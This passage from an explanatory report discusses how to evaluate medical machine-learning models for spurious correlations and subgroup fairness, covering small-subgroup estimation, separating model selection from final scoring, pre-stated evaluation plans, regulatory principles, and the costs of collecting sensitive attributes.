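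Evaluators can also borrow information from other subgroups to estimate performance on a small one. *SureMap* (2024) describes a trade-off between averaging each subgroup separately, which is right on average but noisy, and using one average for everybody, which is stable but hides differences between subgroups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) fits a regression across subgroups and reports reliable estimates even for some with fewer than 25 people. Borrowing works when subgroups resemble one another. If a model fails only for older Black women, an estimate based largely on older people, Black people and women in general may miss the failure.

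### Separate choosing a model from scoring it

Developers use validation data to choose a model's settings. If those data contain the same shortcut as the training data, the choice can favour settings that rely on the shortcut. Won and colleagues (2025) built such a case in *SpurBreast*, using breast MRI scans in which ethnicity was linked to the presence of a tumour in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They warn that a model can exploit such a link to do well in validation and then do much worse on the test data.

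Validation data with the original 80/20 split would also favour model S over G. The validation data should therefore break the suspected correlation too, or the developer should at least compare the models' accuracy in each cell when choosing between them.

The final score has to come from patients whose data were not used to choose the model. If a developer tries 20 equally good models and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be nearly 4 points too high on average. When all the models are tested on the same patients, their errors are correlated, which makes the excess smaller but does not remove it. No patient should have scans in both the selection set and the test set, and the developer should fix the threshold for a positive prediction before anyone sees the test labels.

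### State in advance what counts as spurious

An evaluator who decides after seeing the results can call an embarrassing correlation legitimate. Makar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing which influences to exclude depends on the problem and takes judgement. A written plan makes that judgement open to challenge. Before scoring any model, the evaluator should record:

- the task, and the clinics or places where the model is supposed to work
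- the correlations that count as spurious, the reasons, and who decided
- the subgroups, the fairness measures and the smallest number of people per cell
- the largest gap that would be acceptable.

The group that decides whether a correlation is legitimate should include people who know the condition and people from the subgroups concerned, since a developer may gain from accepting a convenient one.

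Setting the acceptable gap beforehand also changes the statistical question from whether a gap exists to whether it is too large. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) flags a subgroup only if the data show that its gap exceeds a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, a measured gap of 7 points with a margin of error of 12 points would not be flagged, but it would not show that the model is within tolerance either.

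Planting a meaningless number in the data as a cue avoids disputes over whether a model could legitimately use it. Liu and colleagues planted one in census and medical records and recorded the share of predictions that stayed the same when its link to the label reversed. This share measures reliance on the cue directly, even where accuracy is a poor guide because most people have the same label. It does not show whether the model uses shortcuts that were already in the data.

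The plan should also list the results to report alongside the main score. Depending on the task, these could include the weighted evaluation that Pfohl and colleagues recommend, a check of competence for each bias score, or the change in score when a photograph's background changes.

Official guidance covers part of what such an evaluation needs. In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, developers should keep training and test data independent, including by patient and site, and consider important subgroups and confounding factors in testing. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Neither text specifies a test in which the subgroup correlation changes.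 G-AUDIT has co-authors at the FDA but is not official guidance.

### What the design costs

Nearly every step requires sensitive attributes. Collecting them intrudes on people's privacy, and a leak could expose those people to the discrimination that the evaluation is meant to prevent. An evaluator can reduce the risk by collecting the attributes only for the test set and publishing only totals for each cell. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) avoids personal data by using an image's artistic style in place of a sensitive attribute, but this substitute has the same limits as Waterbirds.

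Combining attributes quickly increases the number of cells. Five racial groups, two sexes, four age groups and two labels make 80 cells, which would need 8,000 people at 100 per cell. If the rarest cell contains one patient in a thousand, a random sample would need about 100,000 people to include 100 of them. It is cheaper to recruit people from rare cells deliberately and weight the results when calculating an overall average. In the Adult dataset, Lum and colleagues found that many combinations of race and ten-year age group contained only one person, who cannot represent the whole group even with weighting.

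Publishing a shifted test lets others check the results, but it also lets developers prepare for that particular shift. They can then remove one shortcut and leave others, as happened with the backgrounds and objects in UrbanCars. Bell and colleagues built a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds instead of water and land. By their measure, spurious correlation made the two datasets equally difficult, but the best-performing method was different on each. An organizer could publish one version for development and keep another, with different cues, for scoring. The hidden version will lose its value if developers can repeatedly submit models and see the scores, so the organizer also has to limit submissions or replace the test periodically.

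If a correlation holds wherever people will use the model, a test that removes it can lead evaluators to reject the more accurate model. In the sweep, S is more accurate than G whenever r is above 75%, although S still misses every ill person in subgroup B. Evaluators should therefore report both accuracy for the clinic's actual mix of patients and the results for each cell.
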